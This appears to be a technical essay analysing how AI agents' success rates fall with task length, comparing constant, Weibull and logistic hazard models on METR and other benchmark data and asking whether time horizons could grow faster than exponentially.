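Groups with similar hazards cannot produce a tail this heavy. If every half-life lay between 0.5 and 2 times T50, success would be at most 3.1% at 10 times T50, instead of 9.1%, and below 10⁻¹⁵ at 100 times T50, instead of 1%. Allowing runs to move between states helps only if there are many states. In a line of states where every move has rate 1, it takes about 50 states to bring the slowest rate of decay down to 0.001.

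A heavy-tailed fit to agent data is therefore not evidence against a finite chain. It suggests that a small chain must include some very slow rates, which could arise if a few kinds of task had failure rates hundreds of times lower than the rest.

### Survival that stops falling

Gamma, Weibull and log-logistic curves all approach zero as tasks get longer. A curve that looks flat could still be falling very slowly toward zero, or it could have levelled off above zero.

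With a very small constant hazard, the success curve looks flat over short tasks but still falls over long ones. At one failure per million steps, survival is 99.9% after 1,000 steps but 37% after a million. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a million-step task by splitting it into tiny subtasks and correcting errors. An even chance of completing a task that long requires a hazard of about 7 in 10 million per step. One success is weak evidence about longer tasks, because even with a hazard of 3 in a million, 5% of runs would complete a million steps.

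A genuine plateau appears if some runs or tasks never fail. If their share is π, then

S(t) = π + (1 − π)S₀(t),

where S₀ is the survival curve of the rest. Medical statisticians call this a cure model. In a chain, it requires a safe state that has no route to failure, such as the absorbing success state added to the running example earlier, which two-thirds of runs eventually reached.

It is hard to show that a task belongs to the never-failing group. GPT-5's perfect record on some of METR's tasks is not enough, because six successes in six attempts rule out only a failure chance above 39% per attempt, at the 95% confidence level. For success rates to plateau, some tasks would also need to have no chance of failure at every greater length.

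Survival can also level off above zero when every run faces the same hazard, if that hazard falls quickly enough for its sum over all steps to be finite. For example, if the hazard starts at 1% per step and halves every ten steps, the sum is about 0.15 and 86% of runs never fail. A hazard of 1%/n at step n has an infinite sum, so survival approaches zero. But survival is still 87% after a million steps and drops to one half only after about 10³⁰, so no experiment could tell the two long-run outcomes apart.

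A plateau in the success curve can come from a group that never fails or from a falling hazard shared by all runs. The pooled hazard has a finite total in both cases, so telling them apart requires repeated attempts at the same tasks, not just the curve.

The running example has no plateau, and better repair alone cannot keep its survival close to 1. Even with r = 0.95, the highest value possible when b = 0.05, survival at 100 steps is only 0.87. A run of that length contains about three errors, and each has at least one chance to cause failure before the agent can repair it. High survival on long tasks requires errors to be rarer or less harmful, as well as quickly repaired. Cutting either q or b to a tenth of its value raises survival at 100 steps to 0.985.

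Attempts at repair can also introduce errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that asking a model to reconsider its answer can spoil a correct one, and recommends recording spoiled answers as well as repaired ones. If doubling r from 0.25 to 0.50 also doubled q to 0.06, the limiting hazard would rise from 0.46% to 0.50%.

### How recovery lengthens the 50% horizon

For a chain that settles quickly, the 50% horizon is about ln 2/(1 − ρ). Substituting the earlier approximation for the limiting hazard gives

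T50 ≈ ln 2 · (q + r + b)/(qb).

With q and b fixed, the horizon grows linearly with r. In the running example, each extra 0.01 of r adds about 4.6 steps. The horizon is 153 steps at r = 0.25 and reaches its maximum of 476 at r = 0.95.

The growth looks very different if we measure recovery by the share of errors the agent eventually repairs, c = r/(r + b). Suppose contaminated runs continue to leave that state at a total rate of 0.30 per step, but a growing share of them leave through repair. Then b = 0.30(1 − c), and with q = 0.03

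T50 ≈ 25.4/(1 − c).

The horizon is 254 steps when the agent repairs 90% of its errors, 2,540 at 99% and 25,400 at 99.9%. Raising the repair rate from 98% to 99% doubles the horizon. Unlike in the first calculation, b shrinks as c rises, so errors become less dangerous as well as more likely to be repaired.

If c rose by the same amount each year, the horizon would become infinite when c reached 1. If the unrepaired share halved each year instead, the horizon would double each year, which is ordinary exponential growth. The second assumption seems more natural, since the last few errors are probably the hardest to repair.

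### Could horizons grow faster than exponentially?

The 50% horizons of successive models have grown roughly exponentially. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains this with a model in which steps fail independently, so horizons are inversely proportional to the error rate per step. Error rates typically fall as a power of training compute, so exponential growth in compute makes horizons grow exponentially. Horizons would grow faster than exponentially only if the error rate fell by a larger factor each year than the year before.

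Better recovery can have this effect temporarily. Suppose r in the running example doubles each year from 0.01 to 0.64, with q and b fixed. The 50% horizon rises from 47 steps to 51, 59, 76, 112, 185 and 333. The annual growth factor increases from 1.08 to 1.80, because repair matters little until it is faster than failure. But the factor cannot exceed 2, and growth stops when r reaches its maximum.

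Multiple independent checks give a stronger version of the argument. Suppose an agent makes an error on 3% of steps, each check misses a quarter of errors, and any error that escapes every check is fatal. Each added check then multiplies the horizon by four:

| Checks per step | 50% horizon if checks are independent | 50% horizon if 1% of errors escape every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 steps | 89 steps |
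| 2 | 370 | 321 |
| 4 | 5,900 | 1,670 |
| 8 | 1.5 million | 2,310 |

If cheaper computing let developers double the number of checks every year, horizons would grow much faster than exponentially. This growth may not last, because copies of one model probably share blind spots, and even a few shared blind spots cap the horizon, as the last column shows.

A falling hazard could also accelerate the growth of the 50% horizon, depending on why the hazard falls. Suppose the success curve is 1/(1 + t/T50) and the hazard is halved every year. If all runs share the same falling hazard, the first halving triples the horizon, as before, and the next two bring it to 15 and then 255 times its original value. If the curve instead comes from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, halving each task's hazard only doubles the horizon each year. Both cases start with the same success curve, so extrapolating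 from it requires knowing why the hazard falls.

**The infinite-horizon argument.** *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* quotes the original METR study's argument that an AI able to do every task human experts can, with a success rate of at least X%, would have an infinite X% horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such systems are ever built, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

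*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* objects that this argument assumes its conclusion, because if reaching superintelligence requires faster growth, the current trend may not lead there. The essay adds that a superintelligence might have a finite horizon of millions of years.

*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* raises a different objection, that success tends to zero on long enough tasks if unrecoverable errors have some chance of happening. By the exponential-tail theorem, this is correct for any finite chain with fixed rates, but the objection fails if the hazard falls fast enough for its total to be finite. An agent could also add checks as tasks get longer. In the example with independent checks, a task 1,000 times as long needs only about five more checks per step for the same chance of success. An infinite horizon is therefore possible in principle,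 but only if safety keeps improving with task length.

Another argument is that going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks may require more new skills than going from one-week to ten-week tasks, because an agent that can do a week's work might complete a longer project as a series of week-long tasks. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* finds this plausible but notes that people who do well in a week-long work trial usually do well in the job, whereas AIs can pass many work trials for jobs they cannot do.

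Data up to late 2025 do not settle whether agents' time horizons are growing exponentially or along a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares the two. For the 50% horizon, the statistical support splits almost evenly, 0.55 to 0.45 in favour of the exponential. The essay also proposes a different measure, the task length at which an agent becomes less reliable than METR's human participants. For this measure, the support is 0.99 to 0.01 in favour of the hyperbola, although the result is sensitive to which models are included. The new measure can become infinite even if the agent's success rate still falls to zero as tasks get longer, because that rate only has to fall more slowly than people's.

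In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton thinks it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. A commenter largely accepts his reading of the data but says that the case for faster growth does not rest mainly on that data. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, recorded in September 2025, Rein, a co-author of the METR study, guessed with low confidence that growth had sped up to a doubling every four months but was still exponential.

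Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. Another co-author of the study, writing for METR (2026), accepts that there is a good argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, but sees little data on how strong the effect will be. In the AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts AI progress, changing the parameter for how much harder each doubling becomes can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

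## What the measured success curves of agents show

Most of the evidence on the shape of agents' success curves comes from METR's tasks. In 2025 a constant hazard seemed to fit the results about as well as anything else. Researchers who refitted the same results in 2026 found that the hazard falls as tasks get longer, although measurement errors could explain part of the fall.

### The case for a constant hazard

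Kwa and colleagues showed that their logistic curve followed each agent's average success rates fairly well, but they did not compare it with other curves. In May 2025 Ord drew exponential curves over their charts for six agents and compared the fits by eye. The exponential fitted some agents better than the logistic and others worse, and he judged the two about equal overall. He preferred the exponential because it has one parameter per agent instead of two, and he asked for a formal comparison.

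He also pointed out that the 50% and 80% horizons were growing at almost the same pace, doubling every 212 and 213 days. A constant hazard that halves every seven months would produce this, but so would any success curve that stretches along the time axis without changing shape, so the match is evidence only that the shape is stable.

Ord attributed the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured and predicted 80% horizons to noise, but a fitting mistake probably contributed. METR explained in March 2026 that its software had been penalising steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons. METR's later estimates for the same model moved the ratio of its 50% and 80% horizons to the other side of the constant-hazard value, so the shape of one agent's curve is evidently hard to determine from two horizons.

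Human success rates did not fit a constant hazard even in 2025. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would put their success rate at 6% on 12-hour tasks, but the measured rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the human curve pools people of different ability, which would slow its decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

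METR leaves out jobs made of many separate pieces, which are the clearest examples of the independent subtasks in Ord's explanation. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only in light of what came before. Independence between steps is least plausible for this kind of work.

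### The Weibull refit

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), whose hazard is constant when k = 1 and falls with t when k is below 1. He found k below 1 for every agent, and estimated it at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. He repeated the analysis in February, after METR had enlarged its task suite, and got similar results.

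Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this on 4 February 2026 and gave up the constant hazard. He describes the agents' values as clustered around 0.6, which is the bottom of Hamilton's range for leading models. The difference is not trivial:

| Shape k | Hazard on a task ten times as long | 80% horizon as share of T50 | Success at 2 × T50 | Success at 10 × T50 |
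|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | 0.32 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 21% lower | 0.28 | 27% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 60% lower | 0.15 | 35% | 6% |
| 0.37 | 77% lower | 0.05 | 41% | 20% |

At k = 0.9, the curve is hard to distinguish from a constant hazard except on very long tasks. At k = 0.6, on tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent succeeds about 65 times as often as a constant hazard predicts, but on short tasks it does noticeably worse than predicted. The human value, k = 0.37, agrees with the earlier observation. With a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, it would give a 22% success rate on 12-hour tasks.

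A Weibull curve always fits at least as well as an exponential because it has an extra parameter, k, so a better fit alone would not have persuaded Ord. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every agent. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent tests, because the agents all attempted tasks from the same suite, and anything odd about the tasks or their recorded lengths would push every estimate of k in the same direction.

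Progress between models came almost entirely from increases in the scale s, which stretch the curve along the time axis. Hamilton found no relation between k and a model's size, but he warned that k and s are correlated and that the data are limited, especially for early models that failed most tasks. If k stays fixed while s grows, all horizons grow by the same factor, which is the pattern Ord had noticed in the doubling times. With k = 0.6, an agent doubles all its horizons by cutting its hazard at each task length by about a third, which is less than the halving Ord first thought necessary under a constant hazard.

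A lower k also means a longer delay between the 50% horizon reaching a given task length and the 80% horizon reaching it. If horizons double every seven months, the delay is about a year under a constant hazard and about 19 months with k = 0.6.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull with METR's logistic curve, using a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Each curve scored better for seven language models, and the logistic scored slightly better in the combined analysis. The two curves are nearly identical where success is between 20% and 80%, but they differ at the extremes. According to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's.

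Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A low k would explain this, so Ord expected its k to be close to the human value. He was puzzled to find that its k was similar to that of other agents, while its scale was similar to that of humans, and he suspected noise.

Noise is one possible cause. METR's first estimate of the model's 50% horizon was 289 minutes, with a confidence interval from 110 to 1,268. The fitting mistake is another possible cause, since METR didn't correct it until March, a month after Ord wrote. For strong models, the penalty had raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon, which is the discrepancy Ord was trying to explain. The mistake can't have been the whole cause, because correcting it changed recent models' 50% horizons by at most 20%.

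### Choosing between curves on unseen tasks

In its March 2026 modelling note, METR compared its logistic curve with eleven alternatives, including the Weibull, a logistic with the same slope for every agent, a logistic capped at 99.5%, a curve with much thicker tails, and several smoothing methods that assume no formula. METR tested each method by removing one family of related tasks at a time, fitting the curve to an agent's other results, and predicting the agent's results on the missing family.

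The logistic with a shared slope had the lowest error on both measures METR used. The Weibull, METR's standard logistic, the version with a ceiling and one of the smoothing methods all did similarly well. Estimating a separate slope for each agent seems to add more noise than information, which fits Hamilton's finding that k hardly differs between models.

A shared slope also makes the estimate of the shape more reliable, because it uses every agent's results. Under this fit, METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 0.19 times the 50% horizon, and hence a logistic slope β of about 0.84. Since β is below 1, the shape that best predicted unseen results has a hazard that falls throughout the task.

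METR's comparison did not include a plain exponential, so it did not directly test a constant hazard. Adding the exponential would be useful because a curve with fewer parameters can predict unseen tasks better even when it fits the known ones worse.

### Failures on very easy tasks

Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and these failures have a large effect on the fit. If an agent fails a task on which the curve gives it a 99.9% chance of success, the log-likelihood drops by 6.9, compared with 2.3 if the curve had given it 90%. A shallower curve reduces this penalty, so these failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

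METR measured how failures on short tasks affect the estimated horizons by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this change only improved the record, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over 2 hours.

This matters for the hazard because a few failures that have nothing to do with length can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose an agent fails 3% of tasks whatever their length, perhaps because it misreads the instructions or the task is broken, and otherwise has a constant hazard:

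S(t) = 0.97 × 2^(−t/h).

Fitting a Weibull curve through this agent's success rates at t = h/100 and t = h gives k = 0.64. If 0.5% of runs fail immediately, the same calculation gives 0.88. In chain terms, a small share of runs fail immediately and the rest face a constant risk. The hazard therefore falls only at the very start, and the agent is no safer in its fifth hour than in its first.

Changing Opus 4.6's results to perfect scores on short tasks raises the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon from about 0.10 to between 0.22 and 0.26. A constant hazard requires a ratio of 0.32, so failures on short tasks explain much of the gap for this model, though apparently not all of it.

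### Errors in the recorded task lengths

The task lengths on the horizontal axis are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. A task recorded as one hour may really take 20 minutes or three hours.

Errors of this kind produce a falling hazard by themselves. Even if every task has the same hazard per true minute, tasks recorded as one hour have different hazards per recorded minute, so they form a mixture of constant hazards.

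A short calculation gives the size of the effect. If failure times follow an exponential curve, the variance of their logarithm is π²/6, or about 1.64. Suppose the errors in log length are independent with variance σ², and true lengths are spread evenly on a log scale. The variances then add. A Weibull curve with the same total spread has

k = 1/√(1 + 6σ²/π²).

METR puts σ at 0.78 for a task with one successful human timing and at 1.05 for an expert estimate. An agent with a constant hazard would then appear to have k ≈ 0.85 on tasks with one timing and k ≈ 0.77 on tasks with an expert estimate. For noise alone to bring k down to 0.6, it would have to be so large that only 80% of recorded lengths were within a factor of nine of the true length. Timing errors alone could therefore explain values at the upper end of Hamilton's range but not values near 0.6. If there is also a fixed 3% failure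 rate, however, σ = 0.78 is enough to produce an apparent k of about 0.61.

METR tried to remove the noise by adding more of it, watching how the horizons changed and extrapolating backwards. The table shows the ratio of Opus 4.6's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon, calculated from the results:

| Curve | As recorded | After removing noise | After removing noise, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
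| Logistic | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Logistic with shared slope | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Weibull | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The adjustment raises the ratio for three of the four curves, but every ratio is still below 0.32. For the Weibull curve, the implied k rises from about 0.5 to 0.66, or to 0.73 on private tasks. METR warns against relying on these numbers because adding a comparable amount of noise sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

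If every recorded length is too short by the same factor, the curve shifts along a logarithmic axis but keeps its shape, so k doesn't change. The horizons can still be seriously wrong. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which the public data cannot confirm. Recorded times for the hardest tasks would then be too short, and the error would grow with task length. Success would seem to fall faster on long tasks than it really does, and the estimated k would be too high. Unlike timing noise, this bias would hide a falling hazard.

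### Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty

Even perfectly measured lengths need not track difficulty at a steady rate. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how a task's difficulty for AIs depends on its length for people. METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced this straight line with a flexible rising curve f, shared by all the AIs:

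log(S/(1 − S)) = α − βf(log t),

where α is the ability of a particular AI and β is common to them all.

The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour are barely harder for AIs than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

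Differentiating the formula shows what this does to the hazard:

λ(t) = β · f′(log t) · (1 − S(t)) / t.

The hazard per human-minute is proportional to the slope of f, so it is close to zero wherever f is flat. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of two-minute tasks and 55% of 30-minute tasks. Its average hazard is 0.26 per minute up to two minutes and 0.003 per minute from two to 30 minutes, roughly 80 times lower. The same flat stretch appears in the results of many different AIs, which suggests that it comes from the tasks and their measured lengths rather than from how any one agent works. The drop in hazard therefore may not mean that an agent which survives the first two minutes becomes much less likely to fail in each further minute.

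To check that the bend was not an accident of fitting, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions on two measures of overall accuracy, one measure of the quality of the 50% horizon, and one of the quality of the 80% horizon. They calculated each of these four scores with three different weightings of large task families, which gave 12 comparisons. The baseline was the shared-slope logistic, which had scored better than METR's standard curve on 11 of the 12.

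Both of their models beat the baseline on all 12. One changes only the shape of f, while the other also lets difficulty vary between tasks of equal length. The advantage is clearest when all the AIs are pooled, because the uncertainty for most individual AIs is too large to establish a difference. Much of the gain comes from AIs with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, whose curves cross 50% in or near the flat region. Some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

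For the strongest AIs, the new curves nearly coincide with the old one. These agents succeed on most tasks under half an hour, so the flat region has little effect on the task length at which their success rate falls. The uneven scale is therefore a good reason to distrust the measured hazard of GPT-4-era models, but it doesn't explain the low ratios of Opus 4.6 well.

### A second benchmark

Khanal and colleagues' benchmark is a useful check because it does not use METR's tasks or timings. It has 396 tasks in four length groups, with equal numbers from software engineering, web research and document processing. The team ran ten models three times each on every task. Average success fell to 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, then levelled off at 52.1% on longer ones.

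Their comparison for Qwen3 30B assumes that long tasks are four times the length of short ones, and on that assumption success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts. But under the benchmark's definitions, long tasks take at least 30 minutes and short ones at most 5, so the ratio is at least six. That lowers the predicted success rate on long tasks from 33.0% to at most 19.0%, which is below the observed 22.2%.

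The longest tasks are a much stronger test. They take at least 120 minutes, or at least 24 times as long as any short task. If the hazard per human-minute were constant and equal across tasks, success on them could be no higher than the short-task rate raised to the 24th power:

| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min | Most a constant hazard allows over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
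| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% | 17% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% | 0.1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 8.1% | under 0.001% |

Every model exceeds its limit by a wide margin. By the same reasoning, ignoring sampling error, a Weibull curve can fit the shortest and longest groups only if its shape k is at most 0.64 for GLM-4.5 Air and at most 0.44 for each of the other nine models. These results therefore point to a falling hazard, contrary to the paper's interpretation, and to a steeper fall than in METR's data.

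The benchmark capped the number of steps and the amount of text an agent could process in a run. These limits would mostly lower success on long tasks, so they can't explain why it was so high there. Errors in the task lengths could explain it, since Khanal and colleagues grouped tasks by estimated human times and checked only a sample of these against their own. For DeepSeek V3's margin to disappear, tasks rated above two hours would have to be only about three times as long as those rated under five minutes.

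A more likely reason is that human time is a poor measure of how much work an agent has to do. Llama 3.3 70B did better on the longest tasks than on those of 30 to 120 minutes, whereas a survival curve can never rise with task length. Some of the document tasks take a person most of an hour but need only a few tool calls. The hazard per tool call could therefore be constant even if the hazard per human-minute falls sharply.

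A simpler formula also fits the stronger models in the table. With a fixed 7% chance of failure and a constant hazard of about 0.13% per minute, DeepSeek V3 would succeed on roughly 92% of 12-minute tasks, 86% of one-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks, all within the reported margins of error. The same formula does not fit Mistral Nemo, whose success rate fell by more than half between the first two groups and very little afterwards. Either its hazard fell well after the start of a task, or the longer groups contained some tasks that were easy for it.

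### Which shapes the data exclude

The measured curves most clearly contradict the simplest model, in which one constant hazard per human-minute applies to every task from the first minute. This model fits Khanal and colleagues' benchmark badly. The evidence against it from METR's benchmark is weaker, because failures on easy tasks and timing errors both lower k and could together account for a value near 0.6.

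A hazard that rises over most of the range fits the data worse than a constant one. An agent that tolerates two errors and fails on the third has an 80% horizon of 0.58 times its 50% horizon, while every estimate for Opus 4.6 in METR's note is below 0.26. The known distortions don't explain this gap. Easy-task failures and random timing errors make a hazard look as if it is falling, but correcting for them has not raised the ratio even to the constant-hazard value. The main exception is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose ratio of 0.36 is still far below 0.58. A hazard that rises briefly and then levels off, as the chain settles from a clean start, cannot by itself produce the low ratios either.

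A brief rise on very short tasks is still possible. It would show up only where agents almost always succeed, and there a few broken tasks or misread instructions can cause more failures than task length does.

The data do not distinguish between models with a falling hazard. Weibull and logistic curves predict METR's results about equally well, and a small mixture of constant hazards can approximate either. For the best agents, the data also do not rule out a small fixed chance of failure followed by a constant hazard. The predictions of these models differ most on tasks many times longer than an agent's 50% horizon. METR has plenty of such tasks for older agents but almost none for recent ones.

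In January 2026 METR tried to fill this gap by enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). People had completed only 5 of the 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The change of tasks raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Long horizons are still sensitive to the choice of tasks. Leaving out the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to about 7, mostly because this removes its high scores on RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks.

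METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models lag on work that requires judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings concern growth over time and differences between kinds of work, and do not establish the shape of the curve of success against task length.

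Longer tasks will help with that only if they resemble the shorter ones. If the longest tasks are also the most open-ended, success may drop on them because agents lack judgement, and a fitted curve would show the drop as a rising hazard. Nguyen and Fithian similarly note that the relation between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again if the suite is extended past 30 hours, which a straight-line model would not predict.

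## Telling changes within a run from differences between tasks

Most measured success curves imply a hazard that falls as tasks get longer. A run may become safer as it goes on, perhaps because the agent has understood the problem by then. Alternatively, the hazard may not fall within any run, but the pairings of agent and task that are most likely to fail do so early, leaving the more reliable ones. Which explanation is correct affects practical decisions, such as whether to divide a long task among several agents.

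### How losing the fragile runs lowers the hazard

Suppose each pairing has its own constant hazard R. It survives to time t with probability e^(−Rt), so pooled survival is S(t) = E[e^(−Rt)], where E is the average over pairings. The pooled hazard −S′(t)/S(t) is then

λ(t) = E[R e^(−Rt)] / E[e^(−Rt)].

The factor e^(−Rt) weights each pairing by its chance of still being in progress, so λ(t) is the average hazard among the survivors. Differentiating again gives

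λ′(t) = −Varₜ(R),

where Varₜ(R) is the variance of R among the survivors at time t. This is the continuous-time form of the V/(1 − h) rule for parallel branches.

In 1963 the statistician Frank Proschan used this argument to explain why pooled records of air-conditioning failures on Boeing 720 airliners showed a falling hazard. The hazard was roughly constant for each aircraft but differed between aircraft.

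The formula extends to hazards that change during a run. If pairing i has hazard λᵢ(t), then

λ′(t) = Eₜ[λᵢ′(t)] − Varₜ(λᵢ(t)).

The first term is the average change in hazard within surviving runs, and the second is the effect of failure-prone runs dropping out. A success curve shows only the difference between them. Because the second term is a variance, it is never negative, so the pooled hazard never rises faster or falls more slowly than the hazard does on average within surviving runs.

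Even a constant pooled hazard can therefore hide a steep rise. Suppose the hazard within every run doubles with each further T50 of work. Its total by time t is 2^(t/T50) − 1 on an average task. Now multiply this total by a factor that varies between tasks, following a gamma distribution with mean 1 and θ = 1. Pooled survival is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + 2^(t/T50) − 1) = 2^(−t/T50),

which is exactly the constant-hazard curve. An analyst who saw only this curve might conclude that risk stays level during a run, when in fact it doubles again and again.

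### Data that can separate the two readings

With only one attempt per task, we can't distinguish changes within a run from differences between tasks, however many tasks we test. Pick a task at random from those of length t, and let p be the agent's chance of success on it. The attempt succeeds with probability E[p] = S(t), which is one half both when p is one half for every task and when p is 1 for half of the tasks and 0 for the rest. Testing more tasks would give a more precise estimate of S(t) but no information about how p varies between tasks of that length.

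Running an agent several times on each task shows how p varies. So does giving the same tasks to many agents, provided a model accounts for differences in their ability.

Records of the step at which each run failed would show whether the hazard on a given task changes from step to step, but not always why. If an agent picks a good or a bad plan at random at the start, the hazard falls as the runs with bad plans drop out, even though no individual run becomes safer.

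A more direct method is to join tasks or split them. Suppose an agent succeeds on task A 80% of the time and on task B 70% of the time. If the risk of failure neither builds up nor fades during a run, a single run of both tasks should succeed 56% of the time. A lower rate would mean that work on the first task makes the agent more likely to fail the second, and a higher rate would mean that it helps. Each task is compared with itself, so differences in difficulty cannot produce the result.

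### Testing for differences with repeated runs

An agent with success probability p on a task succeeds in all of k independent runs with probability pᵏ. Averaged over tasks, this probability satisfies

E[pᵏ] ≥ (E[p])ᵏ,

because pᵏ is a convex function of p. For k of 2 or more, the two sides are equal only if p is the same for every task. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* states this inequality as a theorem and proposes the gap between the two sides as a diagnostic. For k = 2, the gap is exactly the variance of p.

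That paper tries the diagnostic only on simulated runs, but *Capable but Unreliable* publishes the figures needed to apply it to real agents. The figures come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that require using software such as email, spreadsheets and online shops. Each of 22 models attempted each task three times.

| Model | Success per run | All three succeed, if tasks were equally hard | All three succeed, as measured | Success on a second run, given success on a first |
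|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 43.5% | 8.2% | 30.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% | 3.7% | 22.2% | 79% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 Thinking | 35.2% | 4.4% | 16.7% | 64% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 18.9% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 52% |
| o3 | 18.6% | 0.6% | 10.3% | 70% |
| MiniMax M2 | 10.2% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 37% |

The last column is calculated from the share of tasks with mixed results. Three runs of a task with success probability p give mixed results with probability 3p(1 − p). A third of that share is therefore the average of p(1 − p), and subtracting it from the average of p gives the average of p².

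Every model in the table fails the test for equally difficult tasks by a wide margin. Grok 4 Fast and o3 have almost the same average success rate, but o3 is much more consistent across repeated attempts at the same task, so its tasks must divide more sharply into ones it can do and ones it can't.

Some of the gap probably comes from task length, since Toolathlon's tasks vary in length. But a falling hazard has to be explained for tasks of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian's comparison in the opening section accounts for length, and repeated runs still agreed far more often than independent runs would. A temporary fault that affected several runs of one task would also widen the gap, because those runs would not be independent.

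Longer series of runs show the same pattern. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) analysed two models that had each attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software projects. One model had the same outcome all ten times on 59% of the tasks, and the other on 65%. A model with a 90% chance of success on a task would have the same outcome all ten times only 35% of the time, so most of these tasks must be close to certain successes or certain failures for that model.

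We can also use repeated runs to test whether differences between tasks are large enough to explain the falling hazard. If a task has a constant hazard and success probability p, a task k times as long with the same hazard has success probability pᵏ. The chance that k runs of the same task of length t all succeed, averaged over tasks, should therefore equal the success rate on tasks of length kt, provided that hazards are spread in the same way at both lengths.

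METR's results for GPT-5 allow a rough version of this test. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two runs would both succeed on roughly 40% of these tasks, and six runs would all succeed on about a third. A mixture of constant hazards predicts the same success rates, roughly 40% and 33%, for tasks two and six times as long. METR's logistic curve with a shared slope gives about 36% and 18%.

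Differences between tasks are therefore more than enough to explain the fall in GPT-5's pooled hazard. Success on long tasks is lower than these differences alone would predict, so either longer tasks are harder per minute or the risk rises within a run.

### How much tasks of equal length vary

Item-response theory can measure how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Exam designers use it to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. If nearly every AI fails one hour-long task and almost none fail another, the model assigns the two tasks different difficulties.

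The version by Nguyen and Fithian gives AI number j an ability αⱼ and task number i a difficulty θᵢ:

log(p / (1 − p)) = αⱼ − βθᵢ.

The difficulty θᵢ is the sum of a curve that depends on human time, an effect shared by tasks of the same family, and an effect specific to the task. The two effects are random, with an average of zero and a spread that can change with task length. These terms don't fully explain why repeated runs agree so often, so the model also lets the success probability vary for each pairing of an AI with a task. This covers tasks that suit one AI unusually well. Human time predicts difficulty strongly across METR's suite as a whole, but only weakly in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

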